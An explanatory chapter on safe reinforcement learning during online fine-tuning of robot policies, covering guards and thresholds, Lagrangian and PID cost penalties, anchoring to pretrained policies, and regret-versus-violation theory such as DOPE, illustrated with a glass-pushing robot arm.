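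The final policies look better. KBSE had zero cost in testing on five of the seven tasks, including the ant, where its return of 5,820 was about four times the next highest. But on the pendulum, it had the lowest return of the five methods and the second-highest cost.

KBSE also certifies a minimum probability that the final policy stays safe, ranging from 0.57 for the mountain car to 0.97 for the inverted pendulum. These figures need checking against the code, because the limit $c$ has to hold in every state but the printed formula for it takes the minimum over states.

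### A strict threshold and a loose one

Every guard has a threshold that sets how cautious it is. Suppose the glass-pushing arm proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 would break the glass. A strict threshold blocks 18 of the dangerous actions and 200 harmless ones. A loose threshold blocks 10 of the dangerous actions and 20 harmless ones.

| | No guard | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions carried out | 20 | 10 | 2 |
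| Harmless actions carried out | 980 | 960 | 780 |
| Actions blocked | 0 | 30 | 218 |
| Blocked actions that were dangerous | – | 33% | 8% |

If every replacement action is safe, the strict threshold leaves 2 failures and the loose one leaves 10. To prevent those 8 failures, the strict threshold blocks 180 more harmless actions than the loose one, or 22.5 for each glass saved.

Replacement actions can fail too. If the recovery policy prevents the glass from breaking in 90% of dangerous cases but breaks it in 1% of unnecessary interventions, the expected number of failures is about 6 with the strict threshold and 11 with the loose one. Two of the failures with the strict threshold come from unnecessary interventions.

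The effect on the data is larger than it appears from these totals, because the blocked actions are not a random sample. Suppose 250 of the proposals, including all 20 dangerous ones, are pushes close to the wall, and every blocked action is among them. The learner sees the true outcome of 220 close pushes under the loose threshold and 32 under the strict one. If the fastest safe route runs along the wall, the strict guard may prevent the arm from ever finding it. Extra training does not fully solve this, since the guard keeps blocking the same kind of push.

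The critic also loses data. It receives 10 failures per 1,000 proposals with the loose threshold and 2 with the strict one, and it receives no evidence that the 200 harmless pushes were harmless.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried two thresholds on their lava task, where the short route crosses a narrow bridge between two pits. The agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. The better choice depends on how bad a fall is compared with a longer trip. For the arm, a strict threshold makes sense when failures can injure someone, and a looser one when the team can replace the glass with a plastic cup.

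### When the critic has no data

A critic gives a confident-looking number for every action, including kinds of action that never appeared in its training data. The safety proof for SQRL avoids this problem by assuming that the critic is exact and that its pretraining data cover all the states and actions that come up in fine-tuning. Srinivasan and colleagues make these assumptions only for the proof and leave the handling of unfamiliar inputs to future work.

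Fine-tuning makes such errors more likely to cause harm. The policy searches for actions that earn a high return and pass the check, and a dangerous push with a mistakenly low risk score may do both. If the critic learns online, it will eventually correct that score after the push breaks a glass. A mistakenly high score on a harmless push can last longer, because the guard blocks the push and the critic gets no outcome to learn from.

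One precaution is to treat actions as riskier when there is little data about them. Recovery RL trains two copies of its critic and uses the higher estimate, and SOOPER adds its uncertainty penalty to the predicted cost. Both depend on the networks' predictions differing where data is lacking. But networks trained on the same records can make the same mistake, and then their predictions agree and the precaution has no effect.

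An evaluator can compare the critic's predictions with what happened. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$, pushes that score about 0.02 should lead to a failure about 2% of the time. If 10% of them do, the threshold gives much less protection than it seems to. The team can use the log to check only the actions that the robot carried out, and has to run blocked actions on a copy of the simulator.

### Testing with the guard off

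With Recovery RL, a policy can train without failures and still be dangerous on its own. The method alters the task policy's data so that a hard push towards the wall appears to lead to a gentle retreat. Training discourages that push only if the retreat earns less reward than another action would. If the retreat leaves the glass in a good position, the policy may even learn to propose dangerous pushes to trigger it.

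Other training signals do more to change the policy. SQRL penalises risky proposals directly. In SOOPER, triggering the guard ends the simulated episode, which lowers the return whenever the policy has learned a better safe route. KBSE trains the policy on the corrected action, so the training data include a good alternative but no record of what the original proposal would have done. None of these signals guarantees that the policy will be safe without its guard.

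To measure this dependence, the team should freeze the policy and test it in a simulator with the guard on and off, using the same starting positions and random disturbances. It should do the same for the policy from before fine-tuning. The results might look like these invented counts of failures in 1,000 episodes:

| | Guard on | Guard off |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8 | 60 |
| After fine-tuning | 5 | 90 |

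Fine-tuning seems to have made the arm slightly safer with the guard on, though a difference of three failures could easily be chance. With the guard off, the arm fails 50% more often than it did before fine-tuning, so its own behaviour has become less safe and the guard has hidden the change. Repeating the test at several points in training would show when this began. The team should also record return in all four cases, because the guard may be blocking useful actions or helping to complete the task.

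The test is only as reliable as the simulator. On a real arm, the team can run a smaller version of the test at low speed with a plastic cup. The team can also track how often the guard intervenes. A falling rate suggests that the policy has learned to avoid danger, but the rate includes false alarms, omits dangers that the critic misses, and covers only situations that the arm reaches with the guard on.

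If the guard will stay on after training, the guarded failure rate describes the system people will use. The unguarded rate then shows how much harm could follow if the guard fails, or if someone gives the arm a kind of glass that the critic was not trained on.

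## Limiting how the policy is updated

A guard decides whether the arm may carry out a push. Other methods let the arm carry out whatever its policy proposes, but change what the policy learns by penalising it for incurring cost or for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. These methods need no recovery policy, and the policy can learn from the result of every push it tries. But they only affect behaviour through later updates, so they cannot stop the first dangerous push.

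### A price that rises with cost

The adjustable penalty in PPO-Lagrangian and similar algorithms comes from folding the cost constraint into a single objective. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected cost per episode. The *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost, measured in return. Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and changes $\lambda$ to lower it. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c(\pi)-d)$, so a small step downhill gives

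$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big]_+ .$$

With a cost budget of 5 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, an average cost of 8 raises the penalty weight by 0.3, and an average cost of 4 lowers it by 0.1.

The penalty can only respond to cost that has already occurred, so if it starts at zero, the policy is not penalised for the first broken glasses. In CRAX, Point Push and Point Circle were the only tasks on which all four methods went noticeably over budget during training. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

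The penalty weight also overshoots. It is a running total of past excess cost, so it keeps rising while cost is above the limit and peaks just as cost falls back to it. The policy is then overcautious until cost has been below the limit long enough to bring the weight back down.

A simple model shows the cycle. Suppose each update changes the arm's cost by 2 × (1 − penalty weight), so a penalty weight of 1 holds the cost steady. The arm starts with a cost of 5, which equals its budget, and a penalty weight of 0. The right-hand columns show the results with a correction added to the penalty weight.

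| After update | Price, running total only | Cost | Price with correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 9.5 | 1.04 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 4.9 | 1.28 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| 14 | 0 | 5.1 | 0.95 | 5.0 |

With the running total alone, the penalty weight rises to twice the level needed, cost falls almost to zero, and by update 14 the arm is back where it started. A larger $\eta$ makes the swings smaller and faster, but in this model they never stop.

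The correction comes from a *PID controller*, a standard device in engineering that combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. With $e_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ for the excess cost, the price becomes

$$\lambda_k=\Big[K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big]_+ .$$

The middle term alone is the ordinary running total. The proportional term raises the penalty weight as soon as cost exceeds the budget and removes the increase as cost comes back down. In the example, setting $K_P$ to 0.2 and $K_D$ to 0 lowers the peak cost from 9.5 to 7.8 and the total excess over the first climb from 20 to about 12. Also setting $K_D$ to 0.2 lowers the peak to 7.4, because the derivative term responds while cost is still rising. It doesn't reduce the total excess further here, because it also lowers the penalty weight as soon as cost begins to fall.

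CRAX's comparison of PPOLag and PPOPID is consistent with this during training, when PPOPID overshot less on every task where either method exceeded the limit. But a steadier penalty weight evidently does not guarantee a safer final policy. On the middle difficulty level, PPOPID finished within the limit on only half of the eight tasks, while PPOLag did so on all of them. Tomilin and colleagues measured overshoot during training only on the easiest level, so it is unclear whether PPOPID still reduced it on the harder ones.

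### What a tighter budget costs

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag with cost budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to all three on every task. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the reward substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased the reward.

For the best possible policies, tightening the cost budget loses at least as much return as loosening it by the same amount gains. Suppose the best policy with a budget of 15 has a return of 60, and the best with a budget of 35 has a return of 90. A team could toss a coin before each episode to decide which of the two to run. The average cost would be at most 25 and the average return would be 75, so the best policy with a budget of 25 must have a return of at least 75. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 therefore lowers the return by at least 15, and loosening it from 25 to 35 raises the return by at most 15.

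In the experiment, trained policies also followed this pattern, and the asymmetry was large. The experiment covered one algorithm and measured reward after training, so it doesn't show how the budget affects the speed of learning. Part of the asymmetry could also come from tasks where the budget hardly matters. On the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, even ordinary PPO ends up below 25, and raising the budget doesn't help an agent that isn't using all of it.

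A team can estimate this trade-off by reading the multiplier $\lambda$ from the training log, without training again at another budget. If training has settled and $\lambda$ is 3, one more unit of budget would add about 3 units of return per episode, at least for small changes. The estimate is unreliable while $\lambda$ is still swinging.

### Why an offline start can mislead

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, found that ordinary offline-to-online algorithms do not work well when there is also a cost constraint. They identify two reasons. The pretrained agent's value estimates can be wrong, and its Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily cost is penalized, can be a poor match for the online policy.

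The first problem is that the Q-values can be wrong. Offline and online training can pursue different objectives. For instance, if only online training rewards randomness, the old Q-values rank actions without counting that reward. Costs are also sparse in recorded data. If the glass breaks on 20 of 20,000 recorded steps, a model that predicts zero cost everywhere is right on 99.9% of them, but its predictions are useless beside the wall.

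The second is a mismatch in the multiplier. A multiplier that suited the offline policy may not suit the policy that starts exploring. If it is too low, the arm is penalized too little for broken glasses until the running total raises the multiplier. If it is too high, the arm may stop pushing. This initial error hardly matters in a long run from scratch, but fine-tuning is supposed to be short, and correcting the multiplier could take up much of it.

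Their method, Marvel, addresses each problem. *Value pre-alignment* adjusts the Q-values to the online objective before fine-tuning begins. *Adaptive PID control* then sets the multiplier with a controller whose settings change during training, so the team does not have to tune $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ beforehand.

In their 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues report that Marvel outperformed related methods and quickly reached optimal performance from both high- and low-quality policies. Fine-tuning became much worse when they used the PID settings from FSRL, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, instead of their own. Making the controller adaptive recovered some of the loss even with the FSRL settings, giving higher reward and steadier cost. Anyone comparing against a PID method should therefore check who tuned it and for which task, since a library's defaults can make a good method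 perform poorly.

PPO-Lagrangian had poor returns in *Failure-Aware RL*, and the researchers suspected that safe-learning algorithms are incompatible with pretrained policies. Marvel's diagnosis suggests a less fundamental explanation, which is that the initial Lagrange multiplier may have been badly chosen. That would be easier to fix, and could be tested by rerunning PPO-Lagrangian on the same tasks with a more carefully set multiplier.

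Another difficulty is that a policy pretrained without regard to cost may rely on unsafe behaviour, and its good task performance is of little use if it does. Tomilin and colleagues trained ordinary PPO for half of the steps on the hardest level of four CRAX tasks, then switched to safe-learning algorithms for the other half. This helped on one task, in which a two-legged robot walks past hazards. Robots trained safely from the start were overcautious on that task and left much of their cost budget unused. On the task with the two-jointed arm, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit after the switch.

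### Exploring up to the budget

COX-Q combines a multiplier with a limit on how far the agent's actions can shift during data collection. Several critics estimate the return of each action. Where their estimates differ, the true return might be higher than it looks, so the agent shifts towards actions with higher upper estimates. This *optimistic exploration* can lead to unsafe actions without further limits, so Li and colleagues control both the direction and the size of the shift.

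If the predicted cost is within the budget, the agent chooses the update direction using the reward estimate alone. Otherwise, it starts from the reward direction minus $\lambda$ times the cost direction and removes any part that would lower the predicted reward or raise the predicted cost.

For example, suppose the arm can change its speed and its distance from the wall, and both changes are equally easy. Adding one unit of speed raises predicted reward by 2 and predicted cost by 1. Adding one unit of distance lowers predicted cost by 1 and leaves predicted reward unchanged. With $\lambda=0.5$, the combined direction is 1.5 units of speed and 0.5 of distance, which would still raise predicted cost by 1. COX-Q changes it to 1 unit of each, which raises predicted reward by 2 and leaves predicted cost unchanged.

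The size of the shift depends on the unused budget. If a step of length $\ell$ raises the predicted cost $\hat Q_c$ by $s\,\ell$, the longest allowed step is

$$\ell^{*}=\min\Big(\ell_{\max},\ \frac{d-\hat Q_c}{s}\Big).$$

With a budget of 5, a predicted cost of 4 and $s=2$, the agent may go no further than 0.5. A step that lowers the predicted cost can have the full length. A second adjustment is meant to shrink $\ell_{\max}$ when recent training costs have been too high. (The printed formula for it has the opposite sign and would widen exploration after an excess. The training results suggest that the code does what the text describes.)

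The clearest results come from four simulated walking robots with a speed limit, trained with ten seeds and a budget of 5 steps over the limit per 1,000. With COX-Q, the rate of violations during training stayed steady near that budget, especially in the middle and later phases. The rival methods had higher rates on one or more of the robots. On the humanoid, their rates were close to zero, but only because none of them learned to walk fast enough to reach the limit.

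Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Both ordinary and cost-limited optimistic exploration led to higher training cost than no optimistic exploration, but only the cost-limited version kept it below the budget. For these robots, most of the improvement in return came from the critics, which discard their most extreme estimates, rather than from the exploration.

In five navigation tasks, the limits made little difference. Reward and cost directions conflicted in less than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and costs were so sparse that the critics underestimated them early on. Training and test costs exceeded the budget during that period and fell later. The step limit relies on $\hat Q_c$, so it doesn't protect an arm whose critic predicts no danger. Chen and colleagues describe the same weakness in offline data, and it appears when the agent has the least experience.

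The pattern from the intersection also held in two other driving scenarios. CAL, which doesn't explore optimistically, had fewer accidents than COX-Q in training but more in the 2,000 test episodes. The last column gives the number of episodes after training needed for COX-Q's lower accident rate to offset its extra training accidents.

| Scenario | Training: CAL | Training: COX-Q | Test: CAL | Test: COX-Q | Episodes to break even |
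|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 1,665 | 193 | 103 | about 2,700 |
| Intersection | 739 | 1,123 | 24 | 14 | about 77,000 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 1,794 | 36 | 21 | about 16,000 |

Each entry comes from a single training run, so the break-even points are rough. The differences are larger between COX-Q and TQC-ORAC, which lacks COX-Q's limits. TQC-ORAC had 3,215 to 3,837 training accidents per scenario, about two to three times as many as COX-Q. Its more dangerous exploration did not make it a more capable driver, since it ran out of time in 887 of its 2,000 overtaking tests and COX-Q never did. Li and colleagues used a budget of almost zero in these runs and switched off the automatic adjustment of $\ell_{\max}$, so the runs mainly test the choice of direction.

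### Staying close to the pretrained policy

ANCHOR, from Cho and colleagues, keeps the new policy near the old one for a while. It aims to prevent early performance collapse, the sharp fall in success soon after fine-tuning starts. Unlike methods with a cost budget, it doesn't need a cost signal.

Cho and colleagues first looked for the causes of collapse, using conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline algorithm that lowers the predicted value of actions the data support poorly. When they stopped mixing the offline data into the online training batches, success often fell sharply at the start, except on a door-opening task where the pretrained policy rarely succeeded to begin with. They also compared online training with and without CQL's conservative penalty, using no offline data in either case. The version without the penalty finished as well or better on all four tasks, which suggests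 that keeping the penalty could limit final performance.

Several common remedies did not reliably prevent the collapse, including more critic updates per step, a warm-up period with the policy frozen, and other network sizes and learning rates. A penalty on changes in the critic slowed those changes, but the collapse still happened. Three measures based on Q-values also failed to predict when it would occur, so a team should keep testing the success rate itself rather than rely on such measures as a warning.

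ANCHOR restrains the policy instead of the critic. It trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(s,a)\big]-\beta_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{off}})\big],\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0\max\Big(1-\frac{t}{T_{\mathrm{KL}}},\,0\Big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the pretrained policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$. Its weight $\beta_t$ decreases linearly to zero over $T_{\mathrm{KL}}$ steps, which ranges from 40,000 to 160,000 in the main experiments. On the two kitchen tasks, the critic also keeps a reduced conservative penalty.

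For a fixed state, the ideal policy under this objective multiplies the pretrained probability of each action by $\exp(Q_t/\beta_t)$ and rescales. Suppose the pretrained arm pushes gently 90% of the time and hard 10% of the time, and the critic wrongly values the hard push 2 points higher. The arm would then push hard 15% of the time with $\beta=4$, 45% with $\beta=1$, and 86% with $\beta=0.5$. A strong anchor (large $\beta$) allows time for the critic's error to be corrected before the arm acts on it often.

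#### The two-phase regret bound

Anchoring has a cost if the pretrained policy is poor. Cho and colleagues bound that cost in terms of regret, measured here against the best policy without any safety limit. Training consists of $T_1$ anchored steps followed by $T_2$ free ones, and

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T_1+T_2)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\Big(\Delta_{\text{off}}+C\sqrt{\delta_t}\Big)+\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{free}}(T_2).$$

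Here $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ is the difference in return between the best policy and the pretrained one, and $\delta_t$ is the most the policy may diverge from the pretrained one at step $t$. The proof splits the loss at each anchored step into $\Delta_{\text{off}}$, which the arm would lose by running the pretrained policy unchanged, and whatever it loses by drifting from that policy. The proof assumes that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the situations the arm encounters, so the second part is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\delta_t}$. After the anchor is gone, the loss is that of the ordinary learner.

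Whether an anchor reduces the total return lost during fine-tuning depends on how well the pretrained policy performs. In an invented example, the best return is 95 per episode. An unanchored arm that drops to 15 for 50 episodes and then performs at 90 for another 50 loses $50\times80+50\times5=4{,}250$ relative to that best. An anchored arm that stays at a pretrained level of 70 for all 100 episodes loses only 2,500. If the pretrained level is 20, however, the anchored arm loses 7,500, which is more than the unanchored arm loses despite its collapse.

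The bound does not prove that anchoring prevents collapse, because its last term takes the later learner's regret as given, with no reduction for having started with an anchor. A second result supports that part of the argument indirectly, by showing that a critic that is accurate in the situations the pretrained policy encounters stays reasonably accurate for nearby policies. The penalty used in practice also doesn't enforce any fixed limit $\delta_t$. Cho and colleagues therefore present the theory as an interpretation of the method, not a guarantee.

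#### Results on six tasks

The main experiments cover six tasks. A robot arm performs two kitchen tasks, and a simulated hand opens a door in one task and turns a pen in another. In the last two, a four-legged robot crosses the same maze after pretraining on different offline data. Every method trained online for 400,000 steps without the offline data, with five seeds per task. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

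| Method | Success before fine-tuning | Early collapse | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| WSRL | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| PORL | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Cal-QL | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| CQL | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| IQL | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

PORL, which keeps the pretrained policy but starts with a new critic, lost nearly all of its initial success before recovering. WSRL, which collects warm-up data with the frozen policy, dropped less and finished with higher success. ANCHOR had the smallest drop and the highest final average, so limiting its policy updates did not reduce its success by the end of training.

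The comparison somewhat favours ANCHOR, because Cho and colleagues chose its settings separately for each task from 18 combinations. This tuning probably does not explain the whole result, since every variant in their sensitivity test on three tasks still reduced the collapse.

Fading the restraint also improved final performance. A control experiment on one kitchen task used a different penalty, which rewarded imitation of the offline data. The final success rate was 57% when this penalty stayed constant and 99% when it started at the same strength and faded to zero. On the pen task, the constant penalty gave a smaller early drop (0.07 against 0.15) but a slightly lower final success rate (93% against 98%).

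When the pretrained policy was weak, there was little performance for the anchor to preserve. On the door task, every method's success rate fell to zero at some point, including ANCHOR's. ANCHOR started at 26% and still finished at 100%. On a larger maze, ANCHOR ended below its pretrained success rate, and a constant anchor did not significantly improve the final result.

These results do not show that ANCHOR prevents accidents, because the tasks measure success and the method was not tested under hard safety constraints. There is some indirect evidence that it keeps a robot in familiar states. On one kitchen task, 44% of the states in the first 30,000 steps were unusual relative to the offline data, compared with 77% when the robot trained with a fading imitation penalty. Cost estimates and guards are least reliable in unfamiliar states, so an anchor might make both work better. It could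 also preserve any dangerous behavior in the pretrained policy.

#### A correction of limited size

The Astribot Team's *SmoothRL* (2026) uses a constraint that doesn't weaken during training. It freezes the pretrained policy and trains a small added network to make corrections of limited size to the policy's motions. Training raises the predicted value of the corrected motion, with penalties for moving away from the pretrained motion and for abrupt changes in speed. If an operator takes over, the network learns to imitate the operator's motion instead of the pretrained one.

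The limit applies only to the arm's motion, so the success rate can still fall while the network learns. A correction of just a few millimetres can make the gripper miss the edge of a lid. The penalty on abrupt motion has a more direct physical effect. In one real throwing attempt, *SmoothRL* reduced the hand's acceleration by 52% and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by 47%. That should reduce wear on the robot, although one attempt is weak evidence.

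### When restraint saves time

Whether a restraint slows learning depends partly on whether time is measured in steps or hours. The two arms in the earlier comparison needed 139 and 18 hours of repairs per million steps, on top of 14 hours of practice. Suppose the careful arm's low failure rate comes from a restraint that doubles the number of steps it needs, from one million to two million. It then takes 28 hours of practice and 36 of repairs, or 64 hours in all, while the careless arm takes 153. The restraint halves the speed of learning measured in steps, but the laboratory finishes in less than half the time. In a simulator, where a reset takes no time, the careless arm would finish first.

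The other main factor is where the better behaviour lies relative to what the policy already does. If the pretrained arm already pushes well and needs only small corrections, a restraint keeps it from learning mistakes that it would later have to unlearn. If the best route is unlike anything in the demonstrations, or runs close to the cost limit, the same restraint blocks the improvement that fine-tuning is meant to produce. ANCHOR's results are consistent with this. Its advantage in preventing collapse was clearest with strong pretrained policies. On an extra kitchen task where the policy started near zero success, Cho and colleagues set the anchor's weight to zero.

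A team seldom knows in advance which case it is in, so it should log $\lambda$ or $\beta_t$ at every update and plot it beside the success rate and the failure count. If success stays flat while the anchor is strong and climbs as soon as it weakens, the anchor probably lasted too long. If failures jump when the anchor weakens, the anchor ended too soon, or the critic was never accurate enough for training without it. A second run with a different schedule can separate the effect of the anchor from that of extra practice.

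## What theory says about the price of safe learning

Suppose the arm has a gentle push that never breaks a glass and a faster push that it has never tried. The faster push might earn a higher return, and the team will allow it if it breaks fewer than 5% of glasses. By the earlier bound for runs without failures, the team needs 59 trials without a breakage to be 95% confident that the faster push meets this limit, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%.

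If the arm rejects a push at the first broken glass, it will reject many good pushes. A push that breaks only 1% of glasses passes the test with probability $0.99^{59}$, or 55%, so it is wrongly rejected about 45% of the time. The team can reduce these errors by allowing one or two failures and running more trials to keep the same confidence.

| Failures tolerated | Trials needed | Most glasses the test can break | Chance of rejecting a push that breaks 1% |
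|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 2 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 3 | 13% |

If the faster push would earn 10 more units of return per episode over 10,000 later episodes, wrongly rejecting it loses 100,000 units, which seems much worse than breaking two more glasses.

A learner that is allowed no risk and knows nothing about the faster push beforehand cannot test it, because the first trial might break the glass, so it keeps pushing gently. If the faster push is in fact safe, the learner gives up 10 units of return in every episode.

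*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a general version of this result. Suppose that every action the learner knows to be safe is at least $c^*$ worse than the best one, and that nothing it observes while taking those actions can show that another action is safe. A learner that must stay within the limit in every round then loses at least $c^*$ per round. Extra knowledge can allow the learner to identify other safe actions. For instance, if the team knew that breakage rises only gradually with speed, the arm could speed up in small steps and use each one to check whether the next is safe.

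### Regret and violation

In the formal version, the learner runs policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ over $K$ episodes. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the cost budget $d$. (ANCHOR's bound used the best policy without any safety limit.) The two quantities to keep small are

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)\big),\qquad \text{Violation}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k)-d\big]_+ .$$

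Both use the expected return and cost of each policy, so a lucky or unlucky episode does not change them.

Theorems in this area mostly describe how fast these totals grow. If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes $K$, the average loss per episode never shrinks. If it grows like $\sqrt K$, then 100 times as many episodes produce 10 times the regret, and the average loss per episode falls to a tenth. The notation $\tilde O(\sqrt K)$ means at most a constant times $\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithms, though the constant can be very large.

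Violation here is the stricter measure, which adds up the amounts by which policies exceed the budget and gives no credit for those under it. This limits how many episodes can go far over budget. If the total is 100, at most 100 episodes can have used a policy that exceeds the budget by 1 or more, since each adds at least 1. A signed total sets no such limit, because policies under budget can cancel out those over it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses this argument to show that, under its algorithm, the share of episodes over budget by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero.

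Regret can mislead in the same way, because a policy that exceeds the budget can earn more than $\pi^*$. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) therefore counts only the positive part of both quantities. In its experiments, the two rival methods had lower regret than the new method at the start, while they were over budget, so an evaluator who looked only at early regret would have preferred one of them. By the last episode, the new method had a regret of 57 and the rivals had 94 and 88.

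There are problems in which no learner can keep both totals small. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) constructs two situations that look almost alike. In one, the learner may act as boldly as it likes, and the boldest action is best. In the other, only the most timid action is allowed. After each round the learner gets a noisy reading of the constraint, and the average reading differs only slightly between the two situations. Until it can tell them apart, bold actions risk violation and timid ones risk regret. If $B$ is the most violation that the learner may expect over $T$ rounds, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest regret it can guarantee is at least

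$$\frac{T}{4}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{4B^2}{\sigma^2T}\Big).$$

With $T=10{,}000$ rounds and $\sigma=1$, regret must be at least 920 if the violation allowance is 50. Doubling the allowance to 100 lowers this minimum to about 46. If the allowance grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$, the exponential factor in the bound stays fixed and regret grows in proportion to $T$. The result covers a simple repeated choice without changing states, but such choices are a special case of reinforcement learning, so the limit does not automatically disappear in harder problems.

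### What a known safe policy makes possible

The strict situation in that construction is hard partly because its only safe action is exactly at the limit. A learner that knows a policy that stays within the limit by some margin can do better.

The gentle push uses none of the 5% failure allowance. Before each episode, the arm could choose the fast push with probability 1 in 20. Even if the fast push broke every glass, the chance of a failure, calculated before this random choice, would be 5% per episode. The arm would therefore meet a limit on *expected* failures, though it would break a limit that applied to each push separately. With one fast push every 20 episodes on average, the 59 trials would take about 1,180 episodes.

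The *slack* is the budget minus the safe policy's expected cost. If the gentle push broke 4% of glasses, the slack would be one percentage point, and the arm could try the fast push in only about one episode in 96. The same 59 trials would then take nearly 5,700 episodes.

According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), most research on safe fallback actions relies on knowing the maximum harm a single step can do and how much slack the safe policy has. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) explains that without any such knowledge, no learner can guarantee safety and also keep regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes, even in very simple problems. The paper argues that doing nothing is often a suitable policy in real applications. That is true of a robot arm on a table, which can keep still, but not of a car in moving traffic.

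How much the learner knows determines which guarantee is possible. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner with a known strictly safe policy can avoid violation with high probability while its regret grows like $\sqrt K$. If such a policy exists but the learner does not know it, the paper guarantees only that violation stays bounded. It measures violation with the signed total. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate case, in which a learner that knows a safe policy but not its cost can estimate the cost conservatively and still avoid violation.

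In online fine-tuning, the natural candidate is the pretrained policy, but the team has to measure its failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% takes 149 test episodes without a failure. With a limit of 5%, the team could then count on three percentage points of slack.

### DOPE: optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a full learning algorithm, *DOPE* ("doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration"), for problems with a small number of states and actions. The algorithm needs a safe baseline policy and that policy's exact expected cost, $d_b$, which must be below the budget $d$.

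DOPE starts by running the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, because its estimates are still too uncertain to show that any policy is safe. After that, it repeats the same steps before every episode:

1. It estimates the reward, the cost and the next state for every action from the log, along with an uncertainty that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ trials.
2. It adds the uncertainty to the estimated cost, so a rarely tried action looks dangerous.
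3. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward, so the same action also looks attractive.
4. Among all the predictions of the next state that fit the data, it picks the most favourable, and finds the policy with the highest return whose raised cost stays within $d$.

Suppose the arm makes one push per episode with a budget of 0.05 broken glasses, and the gentle push never breaks one. If the uncertainty after $n$ trials is exactly $1/\sqrt n$ and the fast push has broken no glasses, DOPE would assume a breakage rate of 0.2 for the fast push after 25 trials, so the arm could use it for up to a quarter of its pushes. After 400 trials the assumed rate would be 0.05, and the arm could use the fast push every time. This general formula is more cautious than the exact calculation, which needed only 59 trials.

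The favourable predictions in step 4 might seem to undermine safety. Bura and colleagues prevent this by making the added cost large enough to cover the most that those predictions could understate it. They prove that with high probability every policy DOPE runs is within the budget and that

$$\text{Regret}(K)\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{S\,H^3}{d-d_b}\sqrt{A\,K}\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. Halving the slack $d-d_b$ doubles the bound. It also quadruples the formula for the number of episodes that DOPE spends on the baseline, which is proportional to $S^2AH^4/(d-d_b)^2$.

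DOPE's regret bound has a larger constant than that of OptCMDP, an algorithm that permits violations, but grows no faster with $K$. OptCMDP is optimistic about both reward and cost, and its regret bound is of order $S\,H^2\sqrt{AK}$. DOPE's bound is larger by a factor of $H/(d-d_b)$. In the two main experiments by Bura and colleagues, the slack $d-d_b$ was 40% of the episode length $H$, so the factor was 2.5. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference in regret could be smaller or larger.

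One of the experiments simulates video streaming from a wireless base station, with a limit on how often the device may use the fast service. OptCMDP learned fastest over 20 runs but exceeded the limit substantially. DOPE never exceeded it, and its regret slowed to $\sqrt K$ growth after the period it spent on the baseline. OptPessLP, Liu and Zhou's earlier algorithm, also stayed within the limit, but it was so pessimistic that it kept choosing the baseline and lost much more return than DOPE. Its regret bound also grows like $\sqrt K$, so comparing the rates alone would not have shown this difference.

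The bound also doesn't match the baseline's effect in the experiments. It is lower for a very cautious baseline, which leaves more slack, but less cautious baselines led to slightly lower regret. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, combines optimism and pessimism in a similar way but uses neural networks instead of a table of states.

### A safety margin that shrinks

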